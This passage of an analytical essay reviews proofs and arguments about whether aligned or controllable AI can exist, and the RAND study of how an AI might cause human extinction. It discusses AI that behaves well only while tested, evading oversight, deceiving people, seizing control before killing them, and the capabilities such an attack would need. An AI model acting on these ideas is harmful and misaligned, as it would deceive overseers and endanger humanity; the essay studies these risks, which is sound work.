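One commenter objected that a function can exist in mathematics even if no physical system can implement it. If the world has three possible states, there are eight ways to assign a yes or no to each, so three states cannot implement all eight. In general, N states allow 2^N such functions, always more than N. Roko replied that the proof is meant to show only that the function exists. But if no machine could ever run the table, or anything that works as well, then nobody could build an aligned superintelligence.

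Roko's better answer was that a much smaller machine could approximate the table. This machine would easily fit in the world, think faster than human brains and give off less waste heat than a team of human advisers. Roko's answer also replied to the point that a real machine affects the world through its heat and delays as well as its answers.

Whether such a machine could exist depends on what humans can do "in principle". If a team of people could reach the best state because they would know what they were doing, then their brains are already a compact system that can reach it. A computer that matched their brains could reach it too, though it would be no more capable than the team. But if people could reach the best state only through a long series of lucky guesses, as anyone could in principle type out the formula for an undiscovered drug, then no actual team does what the table does,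 and the proof gives no reason to think that a compact machine could.

The proof also doesn't show that the circuit it finds is a superintelligence. It treats superintelligences as a subset of all possible circuits and finds a circuit that leads to the best state, but that circuit may not belong to the subset. For example, if people would reach the best state as long as their advisers kept quiet, a table with a blank in every row would satisfy the proof without being superintelligent.

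The commenter who had objected about functions made the same point with a parody. Suppose we reach the best possible outcome by some method. We could want nothing more from a superintelligence, so we call the method a superintelligence. Therefore a superintelligence can produce the best possible outcome. Roko more or less accepted this definition, saying that any computation that achieves the best possible outcome for you is a superintelligence. He asked what else anyone could require. The commenter answered that it must be more intelligent than any human, in some reasonable sense of the word. This is surely right, because people who think alignment impossible believe that the risk of disaster can be low only while no machine has abilities like that. A table that is safe because it does very little is therefore not a counterexample to their view.

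In the same discussion, Roko gave a shorter argument that uses the ordinary meaning. A machine that outperforms ten billion humans at everything must also outperform them at holding back, for instance at not redesigning itself, so it can do very little if that is the safe course. The critic came to accept an informal version but doubted that anyone could prove it formally. I would not call it a proof either, but it supports the possibility of coexistence better than the table does. However, the argument concerns only whether a superintelligence could hold back, so it doesn't affect MIRI's prediction about what one would want.

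Commenters also questioned the ranking of states. Suppose three people rank three futures in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group has no best future. Roko holds that alignment means turning a given ranking into actions, and that the lack of a ranking is a separate problem. We can avoid that problem for the question of extinction, because we need only a future with living humans, not the best one. Another critic objected that people care about how the world goes over time rather than about one final state. Roko answered that the same argument works for processes. This is true if the processes have a limited length, because there are finitely many of those too.

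Someone else tried to turn the proof into a plan. The proposed machine would predict how people would rate every reachable state, search for the state with the highest rating and steer towards it. Roko thought the search was dangerous. Choosing the best of 20 local childminders is probably fine, but searching every possible arrangement of matter in eight cubic metres would find things that are bad in ways nobody understands. The plan included a safeguard that marked down options with uncertain predictions, and marked them down more in larger searches, but Roko doubted it would work in practice. The table proof also relies on a maximum over a vast set of states. This is harmless in a proof, because nobody carries out the search, but it makes the proof a poor guide to building anything.

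### The replacement proof

Roko's *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* avoids the giant table by copying people. It assumes that machines can pass a strong form of the Turing test, meaning that for any human H there is a machine m(H) whose outputs no detector using at most 10^30 operations can statistically distinguish from H's. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The detector may combine humans and machines. It compares many copies of H with many copies of m(H), each living through about a year after starting in an ordinary state, such as sleepy, distracted or slightly tipsy.

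Roko believes that such machines are possible because the brain is a kind of computer, and a different material could compute the same function. Brains are noisy, but they must correct most of the noise, or nobody could think coherently for long.

Roko then defines friendly AI in two ways:

- An AI is friendly if it gives us the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as we would get by continuing the current system of human government.
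- An AI is friendly relative to a utility function U, which gives every outcome a score, if it scores as well as the best possible human team could. The team may have up to 10 billion members and roughly the resources that Earth has now.

To prove that the first kind can exist, Roko imagines replacing the president of the United States with a machine copy. If this made a detectable difference to the world, the rest of the world would be a detector that had distinguished the copy from the president. That would contradict the assumption, so there is no detectable difference. Roko then repeats the argument for one person after another, until machines occupy every position with any influence. For the second kind, the argument starts from the best possible team instead of the present government. Cryptographers use the same reasoning, called a hybrid argument, to show that two systems are hard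 to tell apart.

Nobody would have to lose their job. Computers could run the copies, give them information about the world and carry out their decisions through, for example, robotic police. The people who were copied would still be there, though, and might resent the new government. Current human government has no such second population, so even perfect copies would not reproduce it exactly.

Roko calls a system of the second kind "vastly superhuman", since the team may include any humans who could exist. But a superintelligence far exceeds organised groups of humans, and this system only equals the best possible group. It would also need copies of people who have never lived, whom nobody can observe or scan. Still, a machine copy of an ordinary person is already AGI, so the proof is relevant to coexistence with AGI even if it does not cover superintelligence.

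### How accurate the copies must be

The assumption is that a limited detector finds no difference, while the conclusion is that the outcomes are the same. Differences too small to detect can add up over many replacements. Let e be the most that one replacement can change the probability of any outcome. Two replacements can then change it by at most 2e, and 8 billion replacements by at most 8 billion times e. To keep the total below 1%, we need

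e < 0.01 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1.25 × 10^−12,

or about one chance in 800 billion.

This is the worst case. If only 100,000 people have real influence over the world, e can be as large as one in ten million. It can be about that large for all 8 billion people if the errors are independent and equally likely to push either way, because most of them then cancel out. But developers would probably make all the copies by the same method, which could give them all the same slight bias, such as too much respect for orders.

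One commenter worried that the copies might match people individually but behave unexpectedly as a group, just as grains of sand dropped one at a time eventually cause a slide. Roko replied that if we make a thousand piles from the same well-mixed sand, each will behave as piles of that sand do. That is true if the copies are exact, but a small difference shared by every copy could change how the group behaves, just as a pile may slide sooner if every grain is slightly smoother.

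The strong Turing test guarantees far less accuracy than the proof needs. The detector in the proof is the rest of humanity. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. For 8 billion brains over a year of about 3 × 10^7 seconds, that is roughly 2.5 × 10^32 operations, about 250 times the limit. The assumption covers only detectors within the limit, so if replacing the president made a difference that only the whole world could detect, there would be no contradiction, and the proof would fail at its first step.

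The Effective Altruism Forum version of *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* sets the limit at 10^35 operations, which helps a great deal. Carlsmith considers 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible for a brain, and puts the chance that a brain needs more than 10^21 below 10%. The table shows how long each limit would last for a detector made of 8 billion brains.

| Operations per second per brain | With a limit of 10^30 | With a limit of 10^35 |
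|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 145 days | 40,000 years |
| 10^15 | 35 hours | 400 years |
| 10^17 | 21 minutes | 4 years |
| 10^21 | An eighth of a second | 3.5 hours |

With the higher limit, the detector can therefore run for the required year across the whole plausible range. But a single year would rarely reveal a small difference. Suppose humans would never cause a certain disaster, but each copy has a one in 800 billion chance of causing it within a year. We would need around 800 billion year-long trials to expect to see it once. At 10^15 operations per second per brain, the higher limit allows about 400.

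Roko concedes that a detector the size of the world is overkill, and suggests that a small one around each person would work roughly as well, though the proof would be less tidy. A single human judge working for a year uses about 3 × 10^22 operations, so even the lower limit would allow about 30 million trials, which is a large improvement but still far short of 800 billion. Roko also points out that nobody has to run the tests, because the assumption is only that accurate copies exist. But the assumption defines accuracy by what a limited detector could find, so it permits any error that such a detector would miss.

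The proof is easy to repair if we assume that the copies are exact, which makes e zero. Roko's reasons for believing in the strong Turing test support this assumption, because if the brain computes a function and a machine can compute the same one, the copy has no errors to add up. The argument then hardly needs detectors, and reduces to the claim that machines which always behave as people do would get the same results in the same positions.

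### Good behaviour during the test

Several commenters on *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* thought it missed the main danger, which is that an AI may behave well only while people are testing it. MIRI made the same argument in its reply to Thorstad. Roko replied that an AI fails the test if it later behaves differently from the human it was compared with. A critic compared this to a bank that hires a teller who passes its honesty test and then steals everything he can. The critic argued that the bank would be confused if it concluded that the teller had failed the test, because the test was supposed to reveal his dishonesty before he could steal.

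Roko answered that passing is a mathematical property, like a building's centre of mass, not something anyone does. The critic thought this reduced the theorem to "aligned AI = aligned AI". Roko disagreed, because a human might also kill you if given the chance, and an accurate copy only has to be as likely to do so as the human is.

Roko is right that the argument isn't circular, but the reply changes the assumption. The written definition covers behaviour for about a year from ordinary starting conditions. A machine that behaved like a person for thirteen months and then attacked could satisfy it, and so could one that behaved well until somebody gave it an army. To exclude such machines, Roko has to require the same behaviour in all circumstances. No finite series of tests can establish that a machine meets this requirement, though a machine can meet it without anyone being able to prove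 it.

Roko also expects training to favour honest copies, because machine learning tends to find the simplest model that fits the data, and the simplest imitation of a person would not include a secret plan. Roko thinks that with enough data, training would arrive at the same function that the brain computes, so the copy would also behave like the person in unfamiliar situations. This prediction about training may be right, but MIRI predicts the opposite. One commenter put the chance of an AI ever passing the strong test below 1%, unless a superintelligence already existed to help make it.

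### What else survival would require

Even a perfect copy of human government might lead to extinction, because human government itself might. If people left to themselves have a 10% chance of wiping themselves out this century, an AI that is friendly by Roko's first definition also has a 10% chance of wiping them out. Current human government also allows companies to try to build superintelligence. If MIRI is right that this leads to extinction, a faithful copy would let it happen too.

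The second definition depends entirely on the utility function U. Roko's proof works for any U, including one that gives its highest score to a planet without people. An AI that was friendly relative to that function would cause human extinction if the best possible team could. If U instead puts survival first, the AI does as well at keeping people alive as the best possible team would, which may be very well but doesn't guarantee survival.

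A commenter made the related complaint that the approach only moves the alignment problem to human institutions, which have a history of dictatorship, corruption and genocide. Roko replied that the outcome would at least be as good as without AI, and that Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* would count this as a strong success. Roko is probably right by that essay's standard, which requires only that some people survive.

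The last difficulty is that safe copies do not stop someone else from building a dangerous machine. Roko acknowledges this in *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* and wants every developer to have good reason to avoid superhuman systems whose reasoning people cannot follow. Roko leaves the method of enforcement to later posts, but argues that getting people to adopt a known safe design is a much better problem than having no safe design. In reply to the critic with the bank teller, Roko restated the argument, saying that if we can build a machine that makes human imitators, most of the technical problem of alignment disappears, leaving ordinary politics and the need to stop everyone else from building superintelligence. When Roko asked which of these three tasks was the hard one, the critic answered that all three were, and that failure at any of them would be catastrophic. Roko thought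 that making the imitators was by far the easiest, because developers could use a slightly superhuman AI to produce the training data.

### Which claims the proofs support

Roko wrote the table proof to answer people who think that aligned superintelligence may be impossible even in principle. It shows that if humans could steer the world to a good state, some finite table of responses would steer it there too. This claim concerns only logical possibility, and it doesn't apply to AGI unless we accept Roko's definition of superintelligence.

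The replacement proof gives better support to the claim that humans could survive alongside AGI. If exact machine copies of people are physically possible, and a world run by people could avoid extinction, then so could a world run by the copies. These premises imply that AGI does not make extinction inevitable, at least if every outcome that physics allows counts as feasible. Whether people today could achieve this outcome depends on whether developers can make the copies before someone makes something more dangerous.

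The same proof also gives a conditional lower bound on the chance of survival. Suppose that people governing themselves would have a 90% chance of surviving the century. If machine copies take over the government, nobody builds a more dangerous system, and copying errors change the probability of survival by at most 1 percentage point in total, then the chance of survival is at least 89%. Neither proof shows that survival is likely, because neither includes a probability that these conditions will hold. The companies that MIRI criticises are not trying to build exact copies of people, so even the repaired proof does not affect MIRI's forecast.

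## Proofs that safety cannot be guaranteed

Roko's proofs show that a safe machine exists but give no way to recognise one. Other researchers have proved that no test can determine, for every machine, whether it is safe. Their proofs build on Turing's 1936 result about ordinary computer programs.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. This one finishes:

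1. Take a whole number n that is zero or more.
2. If n is 0, print "done" and stop.
3. Otherwise, subtract 1 from n and go back to step 2.

However large n is, it falls by 1 on each pass through the loop and never goes below 0, so the program stops after n subtractions. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, and nobody has to run the program to check it.

A different program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. Predicting whether a few lines of code will ever stop can therefore require settling a deep mathematical question.

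The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly whether the program will stop. Turing proved that there isn't one. Suppose that somebody has written such a procedure, called Halts. A programmer could then use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

- It runs Halts to find out whether P would stop if P received its own text as input.
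- If the answer is yes, Contrary loops for ever.
- If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it loops for ever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will loop for ever. Halts is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare Halts to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails when an author looks up the entry for her own book and does the opposite.

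*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that any attempted procedure fails on infinitely many cases, not only on Contrary, though it may be right about many others.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that at least one program has and at least one lacks, such as ever printing the letter X. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine correctly, for every program, whether the program has a given property of this kind. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check by counting.

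### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to dangerous AI. They imagine a procedure Harm(R, D) that determines whether program R, given data D about the world, will harm humans. A second procedure, Control, blocks R if the answer is yes and runs it if the answer is no. They prove that Harm cannot exist:

1. Suppose that Harm always gives the right answer.
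2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, which cannot hurt anyone because T has no contact with the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm then runs HarmHumans, a routine that does hurt people.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if T stops on I, and otherwise does not.
4. So anyone could find out whether T stops on I by applying Harm to HaltHarm.
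5. Since T and I can be anything, this would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

For example, if T searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, Harm would have to determine whether the conjecture is true.

The proof is correct, but it applies to a checker that never passes a harmful program and never rejects a harmless one. If HarmHumans were the only way to hurt people, an inspector could reject every program whose text contains that routine. This would exclude some harmless programs, such as a HaltHarm whose T never stops, but it would never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues write that even in the best case some small rate of error must remain, but their proof allows all of those errors to be false alarms. It also relies on a strict definition of containment, under which the controller must allow everything harmless, so a sealed box that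 lets nothing out does not count, however safe it is. False alarms are still a problem, because a developer who blocks too much has a useless AI and a reason to relax the rules.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent program can simulate any other program, and that its programming language includes HarmHumans. A program can meet both assumptions and still be predictable. For example, a program that runs whatever T it receives and then stops, without ever using HarmHumans, is harmless on every input, because the proof assumes that running T hurts nobody.

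### Proving particular programs safe

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), argues that engineers need to understand the particular program they are working on, not every possible program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. CSER adds that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary code.

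Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They note that engineers use formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that a system restricted in this way could help with epidemics or climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about which designs would be useful and does not follow from their theorem. Many of today's AI agents routinely write and run new code, so CSER's restriction would rule out a popular way of building them.

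Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem as an example of a hard problem, and people have since shown that they can make progress on it case by case. A busy beaver is a program that leaves the most symbols on its tape among all programs of a given size that eventually stop. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. When the paper came out, the best known program of size five stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved that about 40 rivals would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof.

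Melo and colleagues recommend building safety in from the start. Developers can make infinitely many safe systems by starting with components they have proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. One of their designs takes an AI model that always finishes computing and adds a judge, a procedure that approves or rejects each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with one that the judge is known to approve, so the system's final output always satisfies the judge.

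This works well for a requirement such as keeping a heater at or below 25°C, but nobody knows how to write a judge that identifies every output that would contribute to human extinction. A judge that checks one output at a time might also pass every step of a deadly plan. Melo and colleagues' result depends on having an adequate judge, and providing one is most of the alignment problem. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

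### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy argues that the problem goes beyond checking programs. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do for a passenger:

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Told to stop, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Told to stop, it pulls over at the first safe place |
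| Aligned | Told to stop, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Without any order, it drives to the gym because it believes that exercise would do the passenger good |

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot have both complete safety and complete control over an AI. If they keep control, they can give foolish or malicious orders, but an AI that overrides those orders takes control away from them.

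Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, supports the claim about explicit control with a paradox. An AI given the order "Disobey!" violates it whether it obeys or disobeys, so no AI can follow every possible order. No human employee can either. The paradox doesn't show that such failures are dangerous, since an AI that answers "I can't do that" has hurt nobody.

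Yampolskiy's argument about delegated control is more troubling. An AI could act on the wishes people would have if they were wiser and better informed, but he objects that these improved people might be so unlike us that serving them would mean replacing us. He thinks they would probably come to value something unsafe, such as antinatalism, the view that people should not have children, which could lead to extinction. This outcome is possible, but it does not follow necessarily from the logic of control.

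Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He reasons that anyone who could control such a system could also control easier ones. That is plausible, but failure in the hardest case would not imply failure in the others, and he grants that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. People might also choose not to build a self-improving superintelligence, though Yampolskiy expects that advancing technology will eventually force them to face the hardest case.

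Yampolskiy also holds that when extinction is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". His conclusion departs furthest from the mathematics here, because a machine without a guarantee of safety may still be very unlikely to kill everyone. He argues separately that small risks accumulate over time, but that argument depends on probabilities, not on these proofs. He writes in the 2020 paper that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk".

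### Newer theorems about trust and self-improvement

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- It is accurate, meaning that it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level, meaning that whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

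The simplest version of Panigrahy and Sharan's proof concerns an AI that checks whether programs stop. They write a program that runs the AI on the program's own text, loops for ever if the AI answers "it stops", and otherwise stops at once. An accurate AI cannot answer "it stops", because the program would then loop for ever. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the AI can prove this, so people can solve a problem that the AI cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checking whether programs enter "harmful" states, provided that the AI always finishes and does not enter such states itself.

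People have the same kind of blind spot. Suppose someone asks Ann, "Will you avoid answering yes to this question?" She is wrong if she says yes, but if she stays silent, the correct answer is yes, and everyone except Ann can truthfully give it. An AI with one such blind spot would not meet the definition of human-level reasoning, even if it surpassed people at science and war. As Panigrahy and Sharan note, it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their theorem therefore sets no useful limit on how capable or how safe a trusted AI can be.

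A proof about a program may also no longer apply once the program modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. The theorem assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the present program's behaviour, not on its code. It also assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never produces output is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its status as safe or unsafe will stay the same after the modification.

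Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even if we know a program is safe, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be, so only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. There, a program is "safe" if it produces an output for every input, and the rule for generating successors turns every program into one that produces no output for any input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right about the successors of safe programs. The problem is real for other rules, such as one where a safe program's successor might run some unknown program T in the background and turn harmful if T ever stops.

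Designers can choose the rule, however. If an AI adopts a new version only when it has a correct proof that the version is safe, it never goes from safe to unsafe, and the theorem does not apply. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no computable gate can determine whether each proposed change is a strict improvement, because someone can always construct a candidate that runs the gate on itself and is good if rejected and bad if accepted. A gate that requires proof would reject this candidate, so the AI would miss an improvement but remain safe.

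Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having a second AI supervise the first would not solve the problem, because the supervisor would need to be verified too, and so would whatever verified it, without end. The argument assumes that a supervisor must either be a self-modifying AGI or see only a limited sample of the first system's behaviour. But the proof about the countdown program covered every possible n without testing any of them. A short, unchanging program that checks such proofs would be neither an AGI nor limited to a sample. Finding the proofs might still be extremely hard, and Gumbau Mezquita states that the results do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

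Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, also argue from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that perfect alignment is impossible for sufficiently general systems. They propose keeping many AIs with different goals, so that no single one dominates. To test this, they ran ten ethical debates among language models and found that openly available models changed their opinions more than proprietary ones. But changes of opinion in a debate are weak evidence that AIs would restrain one another in a struggle for power. A group of programs can also be treated as one larger program, so the theorems about checking programs apply to the group.

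### When checking is possible but too slow

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check all of their possible states. Melo and colleagues point out that a neural network with a fixed number of steps always finishes, and that an input of L bits can take only 2^L values, so every input could in principle be tested. But a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which allows about 10^236 different images, too many to test.

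Checking an agent's incentives can be harder still. To find out whether an AI would gain by attacking people, one may have to compare the best plan that includes an attack with the best plan that does not. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) cites results on the difficulty of such planning. If the agent can see the complete state of a small world, a computer can find the best plan fairly quickly, though the work is hard to divide among many processors. If the agent sees only part of the world, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists generally believe that in the worst cases, the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Saklakov suggests that verifying an AGI's alignment may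 be at least as hard.

These results describe the worst case, and a particular case may be easy. Suppose the network for those images must output a number between 0 and 1. A developer can add a final step that changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, which guarantees that the output meets the requirement for all 10^236 images. Saklakov's own model of an AI that might attack people is simple enough that the AI's incentive can be worked out with a calculator.

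Nobody has shown that a real AGI's incentives would be so easy to check. Worst cases also matter more when an opponent can choose the case, and a hostile AI might deliberately make its plans hard to analyse. The same difficulty limits the AI too, since it cannot carry out a plan it cannot find. But the AI needs only one plan that works, while a human checker has to rule out all of them.

### Why the two kinds of proof are compatible

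Roko's proofs concern whether at least one safe machine exists, while the impossibility proofs concern whether one procedure can correctly sort all machines into safe and unsafe. Both can be true, because a safe machine can exist even if no such procedure does.

Rice's theorem applies to safety only if some programs are safe. If every program were harmful, a checker that always answered "harmful" would never be wrong. Likewise, if no program were a safe superintelligence, a checker could answer "no" every time. So anyone who uses the theorem to show that safe superintelligences are impossible to recognise in general is assuming that at least one could exist, which the theorem does not prove.

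The theorems also do not rule out checking Roko's table, because it has finitely many rows and always produces a response. Someone with a reliable way to judge each row could in principle check them all.

Whether people survive depends on which machines developers build and what those machines do. A machine can be harmless even if nobody can prove it. Proving that a machine meets its specification is also not enough, because it can still kill everyone if the specification leaves out something people need to live. Developers also have to choose designs they can check. They now train large networks first and study them afterwards, so they get little of the advantage that Melo and colleagues see in building from proven parts.

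## How hard it would be to kill every human

In 2025 a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could find a way to kill every human. Vermeer (2025) describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an essay for Scientific American, and argues that "a little math" makes extinction look harder than many people suppose.

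### The RAND study

The team consisted of a scientist (Vermeer), an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count catastrophes that left survivors.

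They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries together have a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if all of them exploded, the blasts could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all the world's farmland.

Pandemics worried the RAND team more, because a disease can spread far from where it starts. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach each one separately. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that the team could neither determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

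Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer writes that a smaller mass of them than the world's annual plastic production could leave nowhere habitable. The study calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the team was unsure what AI would contribute. This is worse for the hypothesis than the essay's tone suggests, because living far apart protects people from bombs and infections, which have to reach them, but not from a change to the whole atmosphere.

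The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The team says an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer adds that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, but thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

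### The arithmetic of survivors

If a disease killed 99.99% of 8 billion people, 800,000 would survive. Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an attacker would therefore have to kill extremely close to 100% of people.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

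The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Even by that looser definition, more than 99.99994% of people would have to die. According to *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer page on AISafety.info, one participant wrote that the difficulty of killing so many people was perhaps the most common argument in the tournament against extinction by AI.

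It also matters where the survivors are. If one person in 10,000 survived everywhere, a city of a million would have 100 survivors, but only about one in twenty villages of 500 people would have any. Many survivors would be alone, without the skills or tools to feed themselves. But if the disease never reached certain islands and mountain valleys, whole communities there would survive with their farms intact. The second case is much better for the species, even if the same number of people survive.

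### What the arithmetic leaves out

The table describes a single attack. The RAND team acknowledges that an attacker could combine several methods, so that no one method would have to kill everybody. It also warns that a small population without a working society would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A few thousand people might be enough for the species to recover in good conditions, but not after a series of failed harvests.

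An attacker could also keep going. If each round killed 99% of those still alive, 8 billion people would fall to 80 million, then 800,000, 8,000 and 80, and a fifth round would leave about one. In practice, each round would be harder than the last, because the survivors would be the hardest people to find. The attacker would also have to keep itself running. The RAND team thinks that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. An AI that killed 99% of humanity today would soon lose the electricity it needed to pursue the rest.

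The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, replies that an AI could take control first and kill people later. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 people in the country. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could keep people working for as long as it needed them, and then take centuries to kill them all.

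One commenter on the reply objected that this changes the subject, since RAND had deliberately studied ways of causing extinction, not ways of seizing power. But if control makes extinction easier, a study of extinction has to cover it. The Dutch example shows only that conquest can require few deaths, since most of the population survived the occupation. Whether extinction followed would depend on the AI's goals.

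### Checkpoints

An AI could do without people only if the economy that supports it could run without them. In a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argue that this gives people several chances to intervene. They note that one species usually drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and then examine what would have to happen before AI could do any of these.

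To compete with people for resources, an AI would need fully automated mines, power stations, chip factories and data-centre construction, along with the shipping and other logistics that connect them. Until then it would depend on humans much as humans depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve people. To hunt people, it would need autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. To change the climate through its energy use, it would need many more data centres, which would first have to be built. Each of these developments would be visible and would warn people of the danger while they could still act.

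An AI would depend on human workers, which is a good reason to doubt that it would attack before it could replace them. But that dependence protects people only if they stop before automating the work. Companies have commercial reasons to automate each of these industries, so an AI might get the economy it needs without doing anything suspicious. Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI could manipulate people into building things for it, and recommend training people to resist manipulation, as firms already do against email fraud. This training would not help if people were building the same things for profit. Richards and colleagues also expected robotics to lag far behind software, and that forecast is now three years old.

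### Barriers and uncalibrated formulas

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, examine a wider set of dangers, including malicious users, careless organisations and companies that neglect safety in order to compete. They borrow the idea of failure-mode analysis from engineering and ask which barriers would have to fail. For an AI that acts against its designers' intentions, they suggest this sequence:

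1. The designers fail to align it.
2. Tests fail to reveal the danger, or managers ignore the results.
3. Restrictions on its access to tools and networks prove inadequate.
4. Governments and companies fail to stop its deployment.
5. People fail to interrupt it once the harm begins.
6. The survivors fail to preserve what they need to live or recover.

The barriers can fail in different orders, and some dangers bypass one altogether. Aligning an AI more closely with its user, for example, would not help stop a murderer who needs it to follow instructions. Each failure also needs its own evidence. Proof that a test can miss a dangerous ability does not show whether remote communities would survive the use of that ability.

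Sienicki and Sienicki present many of these relationships as formulas, but say they have not calibrated them. One defines a "capability–control gap" as the capability of AI minus people's capacity to control it. The two have no common unit, so nobody can calculate the gap yet. In another, the danger from a misaligned AI depends on seven factors, including its autonomy, its access to the outside world and the weakness of safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify how the factors combine, so nobody can use the formula to calculate a probability.

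One formula is exact, because it follows from the rules of probability. Applied to extinction alone, it is:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(extinction without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the chance that humanity survives if a catastrophe happens. The last term covers slower routes to extinction, such as a long decline in births. The arithmetic of survivors is an argument for a high Q, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that Q can be misleading by itself.

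Suppose there is a 10% chance of a mild catastrophe that humanity would certainly survive, and a 1% chance of a severe one that it would survive half the time. Suppose also that only one of them can happen, and that humanity cannot die out in some slower way. Then Q, the chance that humanity would survive a catastrophe if one happened, is 10.5/11, or about 95%, and the chance of extinction is 0.5%. If governments prevent all the mild catastrophes and half the severe ones, Q falls to 50%, but the chance of extinction falls too, to 0.25%. So even a reliable estimate of Q is not enough to calculate the risk of extinction.

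### Methods that no study lists

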